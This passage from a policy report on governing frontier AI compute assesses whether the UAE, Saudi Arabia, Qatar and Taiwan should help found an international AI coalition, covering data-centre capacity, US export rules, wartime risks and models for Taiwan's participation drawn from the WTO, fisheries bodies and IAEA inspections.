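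That position looks secure until at least 2028, when many of the new memory factories should open, and will probably last until about 2030. It could end sooner if AI chips needed much less HBM. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from fewer than one million now. South Korea would then have much less power to hold China back.

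Japan is less useful for counting AI chips because its materials go into every kind of chip. An agreement could start without it if Japan kept its existing controls on China. But a complete refusal by Japan would be worse than one by South Korea, because it would eventually stop both processor factories in Taiwan and memory factories in South Korea. It would probably take longer to overcome. South Korea spent more than three years trying to replace just one Japanese material, EUV resist, while Japan was still selling it some, so replacing everything Japan makes could easily take until the mid-2030s.

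## Do the Gulf states qualify?

The case for counting the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar as AI powers is that they host data centres and help pay for them. None of the three has a frontier AI company or makes anything as hard to replace as a Dutch lithography machine. The UAE is well ahead of the other two, but its case still rests mostly on what it plans to build.

### The United Arab Emirates

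The UAE has a great deal of money to invest in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion through an AI fund (Zawya, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). MGX and BlackRock also led a group that bought Aligned, an American data centre company, at a valuation of $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). Funds from the region may join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, but the talks are reported, not settled (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

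AI developers would miss Gulf investment but could replace much of it. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *The Compute Coalition*. Owning shares in a Virginia data centre also does not give Abu Dhabi the authority to inspect it.

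The UAE has plenty of energy, but its AI plans would use a lot of it. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the country's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus could, at full size, use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Much less computing power is available now. G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the campus, lists three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers among its working systems. The first two campus buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by 8 December 2026, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. A finished building may still be waiting for chips, so the most these two could hold is a better guide to their potential than to their current use. Each of the campus's Nvidia GB300 chips equals about 2.5 H100s and needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling:

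200 megawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 100,000 chips ≈ 250,000 H100-equivalents

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will add roughly 23 million in 2026. The two buildings would hold about 0.6% of the total. The country has other data centres, but it would need many more to reach 5%. With today's chips, the full campus could hold about 6 million H100-equivalents, so counting plans as working capacity, as the flawed 2025 ranking probably did, greatly overstates the country's share.

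Emirati models add little to the Gulf states' case. Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was among the best downloadable models in 2023, although its developers trained it on chips rented from Amazon. K2 Think, released in 2025, builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. No Gulf model is near the frontier today.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are at least as large, but it has achieved less so far. Humain, the state-backed company in charge of most of them, intends to build more than 6 gigawatts, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that one set of AMD-based systems is already serving customers, but doesn't give its size.

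Humain and DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). Humain also plans 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Humain's recent borrowing also shows how far planned capacity exceeds the chips to fill it. In November it signed state infrastructure loans worth up to $667 million, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for chips, enough to fill about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia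 has plenty of fuel, but a data centre also needs substations and power lines.

Capital is tighter in Saudi Arabia than the kingdom's oil wealth suggests. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is seeking outside investors and a stock market listing as the government restrains its spending, and that the company may struggle to find enough customers. Humain has found one customer, the cloud company Nebius, for a planned campus at Neom (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Humain's model family, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic.

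### Qatar

Qatar has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $500 billion and is one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas. The fund has invested in Anthropic, but a minority stake gives Qatar no legal power over Anthropic's models. Qai, a subsidiary of the fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield in December 2025, mostly for AI infrastructure that has not been built yet. Qatar's operating AI capacity appears small compared with the UAE's. Fanar, a Qatari model launched in 2024, is designed mainly for Arabic.

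Qatar has a modest claim to controlling a chokepoint. It produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. A sudden halt in exports would hurt them, but the United States produces more helium than Qatar, and factories can recycle some of what they use. Qatar is therefore an important supplier to the chip industry, but its position is much weaker than ASML's.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
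|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Large, with major American investments | Large, but Humain needs outside money | Large, with a stake in Anthropic |
| Energy | Ample now, but the full campus needs a quarter of current demand | Ample fuel, but new grid connections needed | Ample gas |
| Operating now | G42's supercomputers and commercial clouds | AMD-based systems of undisclosed size | Apparently small |
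| Finished or under construction | 200 MW finished, more being built | First 100 MW at Oxagon | No campus of similar size |
| Planned in total | 5 GW campus | More than 6 GW | $20 billion venture |
| Home-grown models | Falcon, K2 Think | ALLaM | Fanar |

### Who controls Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. The US and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025, with G42 leading a group of American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 (2025) says its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirati president's brother and the country's national security adviser, so the state can almost certainly influence the site's developer.

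Ownership of the chips is less clear. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress about "G42-owned clusters" in the UAE. The 2025 agreement could allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the country, with a fifth reportedly for G42 and the rest for American companies. If that split holds, most of the campus's computing power would count as American under a definition based on ownership.

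The main users will probably be American too. Akin's *G42 and OpenAI to Help UAE* (2025) reported that OpenAI was expected to be a main tenant. Oracle is another partner, and its chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

American export rules decide who can bring in more chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. That many chips would fill about a third of the two finished buildings. Then, in July 2026, Commerce moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. It was not enforcing chip licences for other countries in that group, but it wrote an exception to keep enforcing them for the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United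 Arab Emirates* (2026) gives these terms:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | Not required |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Not required |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not required until 6 April 2027, when approval lapses unless Commerce acts |
| MGX | Required, with a promise of favourable review |
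| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Required unless Commerce approves the company |

G42 and Core42 will keep their approval automatically if they become American companies. Otherwise they must apply again. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. If it did sell, counting chips by ownership could move all of G42's chips from the UAE's total to America's, even though they would still be in Abu Dhabi.

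A lapse in April would not necessarily stop the campus from growing. OpenAI and Oracle have approvals with no expiry date, so they could probably keep importing chips for the same buildings. But the UAE's main company would lose its freedom to buy chips of its own. The country's government agencies could still buy them under an exemption, which does not cover their contractors.

The Emirati government could, without asking Washington, cut the power to Stargate, send police into the buildings or let in international inspectors. It could also seize the chips, which would keep working for some time. But the UAE would then lose access to replacements and probably to technical support, and would put its defence relationship with the United States at risk. It also couldn't easily seize the chips in secret. TNW reports that G42 has agreed to build a system that lets American officials monitor who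 is using its clusters.

A host state controls whether the chips on its territory run and who can enter the buildings that house them, but it has much less control over what replaces them when they go out of date.

### Speed matters more than cheap energy

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled where a data centre makes the most money. Their model includes revenue, taxes, the time it takes to open, and the costs of construction, equipment and operation. The United States and the UAE rank highest, largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany, where they take longest, ranks last.

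A data centre earns nothing while it waits for a grid connection, and the equipment inside costs about the same everywhere. In the model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. Doubling its electricity price costs less than the delay, and removing the usual state tax incentives costs about 60% as much as the delay. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power if it can open a year sooner.

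The ranking is close enough that delays in one country would change it. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If war slowed Emirati projects by 18 months, the UAE would fall to fourth.

This suggests that a host has only a little bargaining power. A developer shut out of Abu Dhabi would lose time and money, then build somewhere else. At the model's American rate, a year's delay to 200 megawatts of capacity would cost about $1 billion, which would be painful but bearable for a company like OpenAI. By contrast, a chipmaker that lost access to EUV machines could wait a decade for a substitute.

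*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, reaches a similar view of energy using a different method, a model of 85 countries that treats computing as an export. (The views are Lokshin's, not the Bank's.) Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and has a global price, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Small problems with finance, regulation or trust can easily cancel out the savings from cheap power.

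Kyrgyzstan has the lowest potential costs in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of installed capacity. Lokshin calculates that if a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large cloud company in a rich country, each hour of chip use costs about $0.29 more. That is around four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Buyers also pay less for computing from a country whose government or courts they don't trust.

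The UAE has largely avoided these problems. It has its own capital to invest, it builds quickly, and American companies have agreed to use its data centres. Only the last of these advantages depends on staying in Washington's favour.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies form a coalition to build AI infrastructure together, pooling their land, electricity, capital and supply chains. They argue that no democracy can build enough alone and that the countries hosting AI will shape its values. The UAE shares the top of their ranking but is not a democracy, so it doesn't obviously belong in their coalition. A coalition meant to limit dangerous AI would have a different reason to include the UAE, because it needs to know which AI systems run there, whatever its members think of the government.

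### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

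Iran's armed forces issued a video in April warning that Stargate UAE could be the next target. The video showed a map of the site, whose location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

The UAE has since begun to change its plans. Officials and industry executives told Reuters the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

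So far the war has done more to change the design than to stop construction. The first 200 megawatts of buildings were ready in 2026, as planned, though in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* the UAE Embassy had promised 500 megawatts by then. Saudi Arabia's Humain also says it is on schedule. The later phases are harder to judge, because Reuters could not establish how much the redesign would cost or how long it would take.

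The war also helped the UAE get chips. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the department's export-control bureau, BIS, lists the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July changes. Because Washington granted this access partly as a reward for wartime help, the UAE could find it hard to keep if the two governments fell out.

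The new layout would make inspection harder for an AI agency. Inspectors would have to visit many sites instead of one campus, and a data centre inside a mountain is harder to find by satellite. It would still need a large power supply and a way to get rid of heat, so the UAE could hardly hide a big one completely.

### The security case against building abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that an adversary may see frontier data centres abroad as a way to hurt a rival. The attacks on Amazon are the clearest evidence for this objection to building them there. Iran could reach Abu Dhabi with weapons that could not reach Texas. Spreading the chips across several sites would limit the damage from each strike but leave more places to defend.

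Critics of the July rule worry more about China, fearing that Beijing could rent Emirati computing power, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change will strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). His company benefits from the rule, but there have been real concessions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

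These safeguards are better at catching a large Chinese customer than at stopping a thief. Someone who copied a model's weights from a data centre in Abu Dhabi could run the model elsewhere, and a record of who rented the chips might not reveal the theft. American data centres face this danger too, but abroad a developer also has to trust the host government's police and intelligence services not to enter the building by force.

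### Should a host be a founder?

The argument for including the UAE is that inspectors can enter a data centre there only with the government's permission. If the UAE stayed out of the coalition, it could host developers whose projects were banned at home.

Cutting off new chips would not remove this danger quickly, because the existing ones could already do a great deal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If the two finished buildings were full and ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is a reasonable rate for a large training run, they would reach the limit in under three hours:

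10^24 ÷ (250,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 10,000 seconds

But this argument applies to far more states than the UAE. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would need only about three days, and Malaysia and many other countries could host one. If every possible refuge became a founder, the coalition would no longer be small. It makes more sense to require all these states to join as ordinary members and admit inspectors.

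A defender of the Emirati claim could reply that a government is unlikely to accept inspections it had no part in designing, so the UAE might refuse to join or delay until its campus was much larger. That risk justifies consulting the UAE early, particularly on how to protect tenants' secrets during inspections. But because the UAE needs American chips, the founders could probably secure access for inspectors without giving it a veto over the rules.

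That dependence is the main argument against a founding seat. Congress is considering several bills to tighten chip controls, and Hancock reports that Nvidia's recent turmoil has given the bills' supporters new arguments. If Washington stopped approving exports, the Emirati share of world compute would shrink every year as others bought newer chips. The UAE would then keep a permanent seat after losing the share that justified it.

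However, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. The United States can order an American tenant to stop, but it would need Emirati cooperation to check that a company owned by G42 had obeyed such an order. The UAE therefore has real power as long as the installed chips remain useful, even if it needed American permission to get them.

The UAE's ability to switch off training runs on its territory would be most valuable if American companies moved forbidden runs there and Washington allowed them. But switching them off would mean acting against the country that supplies the UAE's chips and helps defend it from Iran, so the founders shouldn't count on the UAE to do it.

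On present evidence, the UAE should be an early member but not a founder, and the case for Saudi Arabia and Qatar is weaker still. A coalition could let these states qualify later by setting a compute threshold that includes only chips that are running and have been counted by inspectors. With today's chips, 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 would require about 1.7 gigawatts of working capacity, more than eight times what the two finished buildings could supply. That requirement would rise as the rest of the world added compute.

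## How could Taiwan take part without recognised statehood?

Taiwan's chokepoint claim is at least as strong as the Dutch one, but most governments don't recognise it as a state, and most treaties admit only states. It still takes part in some international arrangements, and the two most relevant to an AI coalition are its full membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a trading territory and its inspection by the IAEA without membership. Inspection could probably work even with China in the coalition, but membership with a real say over AI probably could not.

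### TSMC's position

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and, by Akimitsu's figures, does about 90% of advanced packaging. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend line, which amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's output this year.

TSMC is also building factories abroad. By early 2026 its plans were roughly these:

| Site | Production | Most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | Since late 2024 | 4-nanometre, including Nvidia's Blackwell |
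| Arizona, second factory | Planned for 2027 | 3-nanometre |
| Arizona, third factory | Planned by about 2030 | 2-nanometre or better |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Since late 2024 | 12-nanometre, with 3-nanometre planned next door |
| Dresden, Germany | Planned for 2027 | 12-nanometre, mostly for cars and industry |

Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan, because TSMC has had to fly them there for packaging. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year deal with the packaging company Amkor to do more of this work in the United States, but Amkor had not expected its new Arizona plant to start before 2028. TSMC has said its Arizona site, once complete, will hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan, so nobody is likely to replace the island's factories before the 2030s.

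Taiwan's government licenses exports of advanced chips. Its clearest attempt to exchange chips for diplomatic standing came in September 2025, when it restricted chip sales to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's office out of the capital. It acted very cautiously, suspending the measure two days later.

Taiwan does worse on the other conditions for chokepoint power. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, American tools and Japanese chemicals. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, buys most of its weapons from the United States and faces a Chinese military threat, so refusing either superpower would be very risky. Its officials prefer to advertise its reliability. At a trade show in September, they presented Taiwan as a dependable democratic supplier willing to share its gains with like-minded partners, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*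 (2026).

### What Resolution 2758 settled

The government of the Republic of China lost a civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat at the UN for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971, the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to give the seat to the People's Republic (United Nations, 1971). Resolution 2758 recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate representatives and decided to "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then Taiwan's ruler, from the UN and all related organisations.

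The operative text does not mention Taiwan. It settles which government represents China, but not whether Taiwan belongs to China or could take part under another name. China Books Review's *The inevitable vote* points out that, legally, the Assembly transferred China's credentials and did not expel a member. Expulsion would have had to go through the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

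Some governments noticed the gap at the time. Belgium voted for the resolution, but according to a United Nations record, its delegate said that if Taiwan's representatives had wanted a seat for a state other than China, members should have debated the question and settled it "in a positive manner". Members never voted on that question, partly because Chiang's government still claimed to represent all of China.

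Three readings compete today:

- Beijing holds that the resolution confirmed Taiwan as part of China, so Taiwan can take part in international bodies only on terms that Beijing accepts.
- Taipei holds that the resolution dealt only with China's seat and gave Beijing no right to speak for Taiwan's people.
- Washington recognises Beijing as China's only legal government and "acknowledges" its claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. In the American view, the resolution doesn't bar Taiwan from taking part in UN bodies.

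The resolution's wording supports the reading held by Taipei and Washington, but the UN follows Beijing's in practice. UN officials treat Taiwan as a Chinese province, and they cited the resolution in 2007 when they rejected Taiwan's membership application.

Winning the argument over the resolution would not open most treaties to Taiwan. Many are open to "all states" or to members of the UN and its agencies, and the official who keeps the list of parties follows UN practice on who qualifies. As a result, Taiwan could not join the Chemical Weapons Convention or any of the four main groups that coordinate export controls, as the White House told Congress when it submitted a nuclear agreement with Taiwan in 2014. An AI coalition can avoid the problem by writing its own membership clause, which need not use the word "states".

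### Membership as a territory

The WTO is open to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. It inherited the second category from a 1947 trade agreement that had to accommodate colonies with their own tariffs. Taiwan applied in 1990 and joined on 1 January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". China had joined three weeks earlier, because members had agreed in 1992 that it should go first.

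Taiwan is a member under a clumsy name, but it votes, negotiates and has brought legal disputes against other members. No other large body that includes China gives it as large a role.

An AI treaty could copy the clause by admitting any state or "separate export-control territory", meaning a government with full power to license exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan fits that description without anyone deciding whether it is a state. But Hong Kong might fit it too, since it runs its own licensing system and is a WTO member. China could then claim a second seat. The founders could prevent this by also requiring the territory to make a minimum share of the world's AI chips.

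China's consent is the harder problem. In China Daily's *Q&A* (2025), Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accepts that Taiwan can take part, through "tailored arrangements", in intergovernmental bodies that admit regions as well as states. So Beijing can accept the category itself. But when China let Taiwan into the WTO, China was seeking membership too, and a vote on tariffs is much less sensitive than one on military-grade computing. If the council acted by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan could veto rules that bind China. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to that.

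In a coalition without China, the clause is the best option available because members could truthfully tell Beijing that they had given Taiwan no status it didn't already have at the World Trade Organization.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) uses a looser version. Its members are "economies", and Taiwan joined as "Chinese Taipei" in 1991, together with China and Hong Kong. By agreement, Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' summit instead of attending. This arrangement has survived every change of government in Taipei, but APEC makes few binding decisions, so Beijing has had little to lose by accepting it. An AI body could use the same formula for technical talks, but it would be a poor basis for promises about inspections.

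### Invitations that stopped

Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, as an observer from 2009 to 2016. In 2013 it was also a guest at the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It needed an invitation to attend each, and both invitations followed consultations with Beijing.

The invitations stopped after the Democratic Progressive Party took office in May 2016. The new government did not accept the "1992 consensus", an understanding that there is one China, which Taiwan's Nationalists say each side may interpret for itself. According to the Taiwan Affairs Office, this removed the political basis for the invitations. ICAO did not invite Taiwan that autumn, and the health assembly stopped inviting it in 2017.

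Taiwan lost its invitations after 2016 although its hospitals and airports were just as important as before, so its usefulness did not protect its place. A Nationalist victory in the next presidential election, in January 2028, might bring the invitations back. A coalition can't rely on chip data that might disappear after an election. Observer status would be safer if China were outside the coalition, but the members could then offer Taiwan something better.

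### Fishing entities

Fisheries bodies found a more durable way to include Taiwan. They needed one because Taiwan has one of the world's largest deep-sea fleets, and catch limits that left it out would fail. A 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks also applies to "fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas. In the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, a fishing entity can take part in decisions once it agrees in writing to be bound by the rules. Taiwan has taken part on these terms since 2004, alongside China.

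Only states could join the southern bluefin tuna commission's treaty, so the commission's members set up an "Extended Commission" that includes Taiwan. The extended body's decisions become decisions of the original commission unless it objects.

The same reasoning applies well to chips. "Chip-producing entity" describes what Taiwan does without addressing whether it is a state. If China is in the coalition, this label may be Taiwan's best hope of a vote, perhaps only on the rules for factories. But Beijing would care far more about AI than about tuna, and it might let Taiwan speak but not vote. A coalition without China that had already written a states-only treaty could use an extended council to include Taiwan without amending the treaty.

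### How the IAEA kept inspecting

Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. It dates from September 1964, when a three-way agreement with the United States transferred inspections to the agency. The three parties signed a replacement on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote and three days before the agency's Board gave China's place to Beijing. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) reproduces the replacement agreement.

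The agency did not publish the agreement until March 1972. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972), whose government had proposed the Board's decision, believed that officials had waited until a Board meeting was over to avoid a debate. The agency's lawyers held that agreements signed before the decision stayed valid unless the Board ruled otherwise. Inspectors went to Taiwan that October. The embassy reported that they were worried about a Canadian reactor that might let Taiwan produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year.

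Beijing told Canada that it rejected any contact between the IAEA and Taiwan, according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972). But China was not yet interested in joining the agency and didn't insist. *Proposal from Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu to Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ecobescu, 1972) recommended that Romania do no more than inform Beijing and ask for its suggestions.

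The inspections therefore survived partly because they would continue unless someone decided to stop them. They went on after China joined the agency in 1984. *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, a log kept by the island's Nuclear Safety Commission, records 68 person-days of work in the first half of 2025, at power stations, a research institute and a university. The agency deals with Taiwan's status mostly in footnotes, such as the one that adds "Taiwan, China" to the count of states covered in a 2025 IAEA report on safeguards.

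### The three-way agreement, step by step

The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel, and with them came a right to check how Taiwan used them. The 1964 agreement passed that job to the agency, and its 1971 replacement sets out the procedure:

1. Taiwan and the United States report each transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. The agency adds the items to an inventory. The inventory also takes in any plutonium that Taiwan produces with them and any building that contains them.
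3. The agency's inspectors check everything on the inventory, and the United States suspends its own inspection rights over it.
4. If the agency can no longer do the work, the items come off the inventory, American rights revive, and the agency may give Washington what it knows.

Taiwan signed as a full party. It can take a dispute to a tribunal and name one of the arbitrators. It can also leave on six months' notice, although plutonium already produced stays under inspection.

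When Washington broke off relations with Taipei in 1979, an American law kept the agreement in force. The two sides now deal with each other through unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. These offices are the parties to the agreement that the White House sent to Congress in 2014, which requires IAEA safeguards on all of Taiwan's nuclear activities, wherever the equipment came from. If the IAEA stopped inspecting and nobody arranged a replacement, American-appointed staff could enter the sites, though Taiwan could reject individual inspectors on reasonable grounds.

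Squassoni (2014), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, told the Senate that the three-way agreement was the "functional equivalent" of full safeguards under the NPT. This fairly describes its coverage today, but its early record was much worse. Taiwan reportedly ran a secret weapons programme from the mid-1960s into the 1980s, partly while inspections were under way.

The arrangement worked largely because a stronger government, the United States, was willing to act on what it learned. Washington secretly confronted Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Taiwan's Nuclear Program, 1976-1980*. Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's leader by then, complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", according to Carnegie Endowment (2007). In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected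 with evidence, the United States made Taiwan close its Canadian reactor.

### A version for chip factories

An AI agency, Taiwan and the United States could sign a similar agreement. Its inventory might start with EUV machines, advanced packaging lines and HBM stacks imported from South Korea. Any AI processor made with them would be added automatically, as plutonium is.

Packaging plants are probably the best place to count AI chips. Nearly every leading AI chip passes through one, and inspectors there would see less of how TSMC prints its circuits than at the plants that make the chips. They could also compare the number of HBM stacks that arrive with the number of processors that leave, and ask for an explanation if there are far fewer processors than the stacks should yield after allowing for defects.

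Monitoring chip production would take much more work than the nuclear inspections, which took sixty-eight person-days in six months, or about half of one inspector's working time. TSMC makes millions of AI chips a year, so an agency would need permanent staff and automatic counters in several plants.

Taiwan would also have more bargaining power than it did in the 1970s, when it needed American reactors and fuel. American companies now need Taiwanese chips, and Washington could not cut off TSMC's tools without damaging its own AI industry. Taiwan could therefore ask for better terms than it got in 1971.

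The United States is also an awkward guarantor because it is the largest buyer of Taiwanese AI chips, whereas it had no interest in a Taiwanese bomb. If an agreement limited American companies as well as Chinese ones, Beijing would not trust Washington to take over the inspections, because the Americans would be checking their own supplier. A coalition that included China would need a different fallback, perhaps inspectors from a third country that both governments accepted.

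It would also lack the lucky timing that let the IAEA's inspections continue. If China sat on the council from the first day, it could refuse to authorise any agreement with Taiwan. The founders would do better to settle that agreement before the treaty took effect, and provide for inspections to continue unless the council voted to end them.

China might accept this. It gained little from inspections in Taiwan in 1972, but today it would need them to know how many chips its main rival was getting. It would probably insist on the name "Taiwan, China". Taipei would want to keep Chinese inspectors out of TSMC's plants, so the right to reject individual inspectors would matter much more than it ever has in the nuclear agreement.

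### Pax Silica, or attending without signing

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but excluding China from a coalition doesn't automatically make Taiwan a member. Taiwan's deputy digital minister attended the second meeting of the US-led Pax Silica coalition in Washington on 25 June 2026, although Taiwan had not signed the coalition's declaration, according to フォーカス台湾's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席 「AI革命の重要な担い手」＝米国務省* (2026). The State Department praised the role of Taiwan's advanced manufacturing in the AI revolution. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reported that a senior American diplomat told the meeting that advanced chips must stay in the hands of trusted partners.

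One likely explanation is that some members don't want to sign a multilateral text beside Taiwan, because of their own policies or because they fear Chinese retaliation. Attending without signing hardly matters for a declaration of principles, but it would leave TSMC outside the rules of a treaty with inspections. The two unofficial offices could address this by signing a parallel agreement with the same obligations, though Taiwan's duties would then depend on its relationship with one member.

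Taiwan has also tried starting its own body, launching the World Alliance for Disaster Management in September 2026. President Lai Ching-te called it the first intergovernmental organisation that Taiwan had led and established in 55 years (Huljak (2026), in *A table, not a seat*). Disaster relief is easy for other governments to support, but an AI body founded in Taipei would need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to join openly. That would provoke Beijing at least as much as if those countries admitted Taiwan to a body of their own.

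### Could TSMC sign instead?

A company doesn't need diplomatic recognition to sign a contract, so an agency could sign one with TSMC that requires the company to report to it, admit inspectors and refuse certain customers. TSMC already does some of this for the United States. Under a US rule from January 2025, chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company shows otherwise.

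One case behind that rule shows the weakness of relying on a company. In 2024, analysts found dies made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made them for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei. If a contract had required TSMC to report its customers, it would have reported Sophgo rather than Huawei.

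TSMC couldn't act without its government. Taiwanese law punishes people who pass key chip technology to foreign powers, so employees would need official permission to show inspectors almost anything. A contract with TSMC also wouldn't bind other Taiwanese companies, such as the packaging firm ASE.

A contract would appeal to a coalition that includes China because Beijing would not have to deal with Taiwan's government. Taipei might refuse permission for the same reason, since others would be settling the future of its main industry without it. A coalition without China has little reason to bypass Taiwan's government and could use company reports to supplement an agreement with Taipei.

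### Each device with and without China

| Device | With China in the coalition | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Separate territory, as in the WTO | Possible in form, but a veto for Taiwan is very unlikely | Best option, with full membership |
| "Economy", as in APEC | Suitable for technical talks | Weaker than what members could offer |
| Observer or guest | Could end after an election in Taiwan | Safe, but gives no vote |
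| "Entity", as in fisheries | Best chance of a limited vote | Useful if the treaty already admits only states |
| Three-way inspection agreement | Most workable, with a fallback other than Washington | Works, but leaves Taiwan with duties and no vote |
| Attendance without signing | Leaves factories outside the rules | Same problem |
| Contract with TSMC | Avoids the status question, but needs Taipei's permission | Useful supplement |

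### What Taiwan would gain and lose

Full membership would give Taiwan a vote on rules that affect chips, its most important export. It would also give other governments a practical reason to deal with Taipei regularly, which it has sought for decades. Inspection alone would offer Taiwan much less. It would reassure customers and both superpowers about where the chips go, but the IAEA has inspected Taiwan for more than half a century without restoring its seat.

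The drawbacks are easier to see. Inspectors would learn details about TSMC's output that competitors would like to know. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows the council to cap world chip production, and Beijing would be one of the two governments setting the cap. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips discourages a Chinese attack. Inspections would not weaken that protection much, if it exists, but a low cap on production might.

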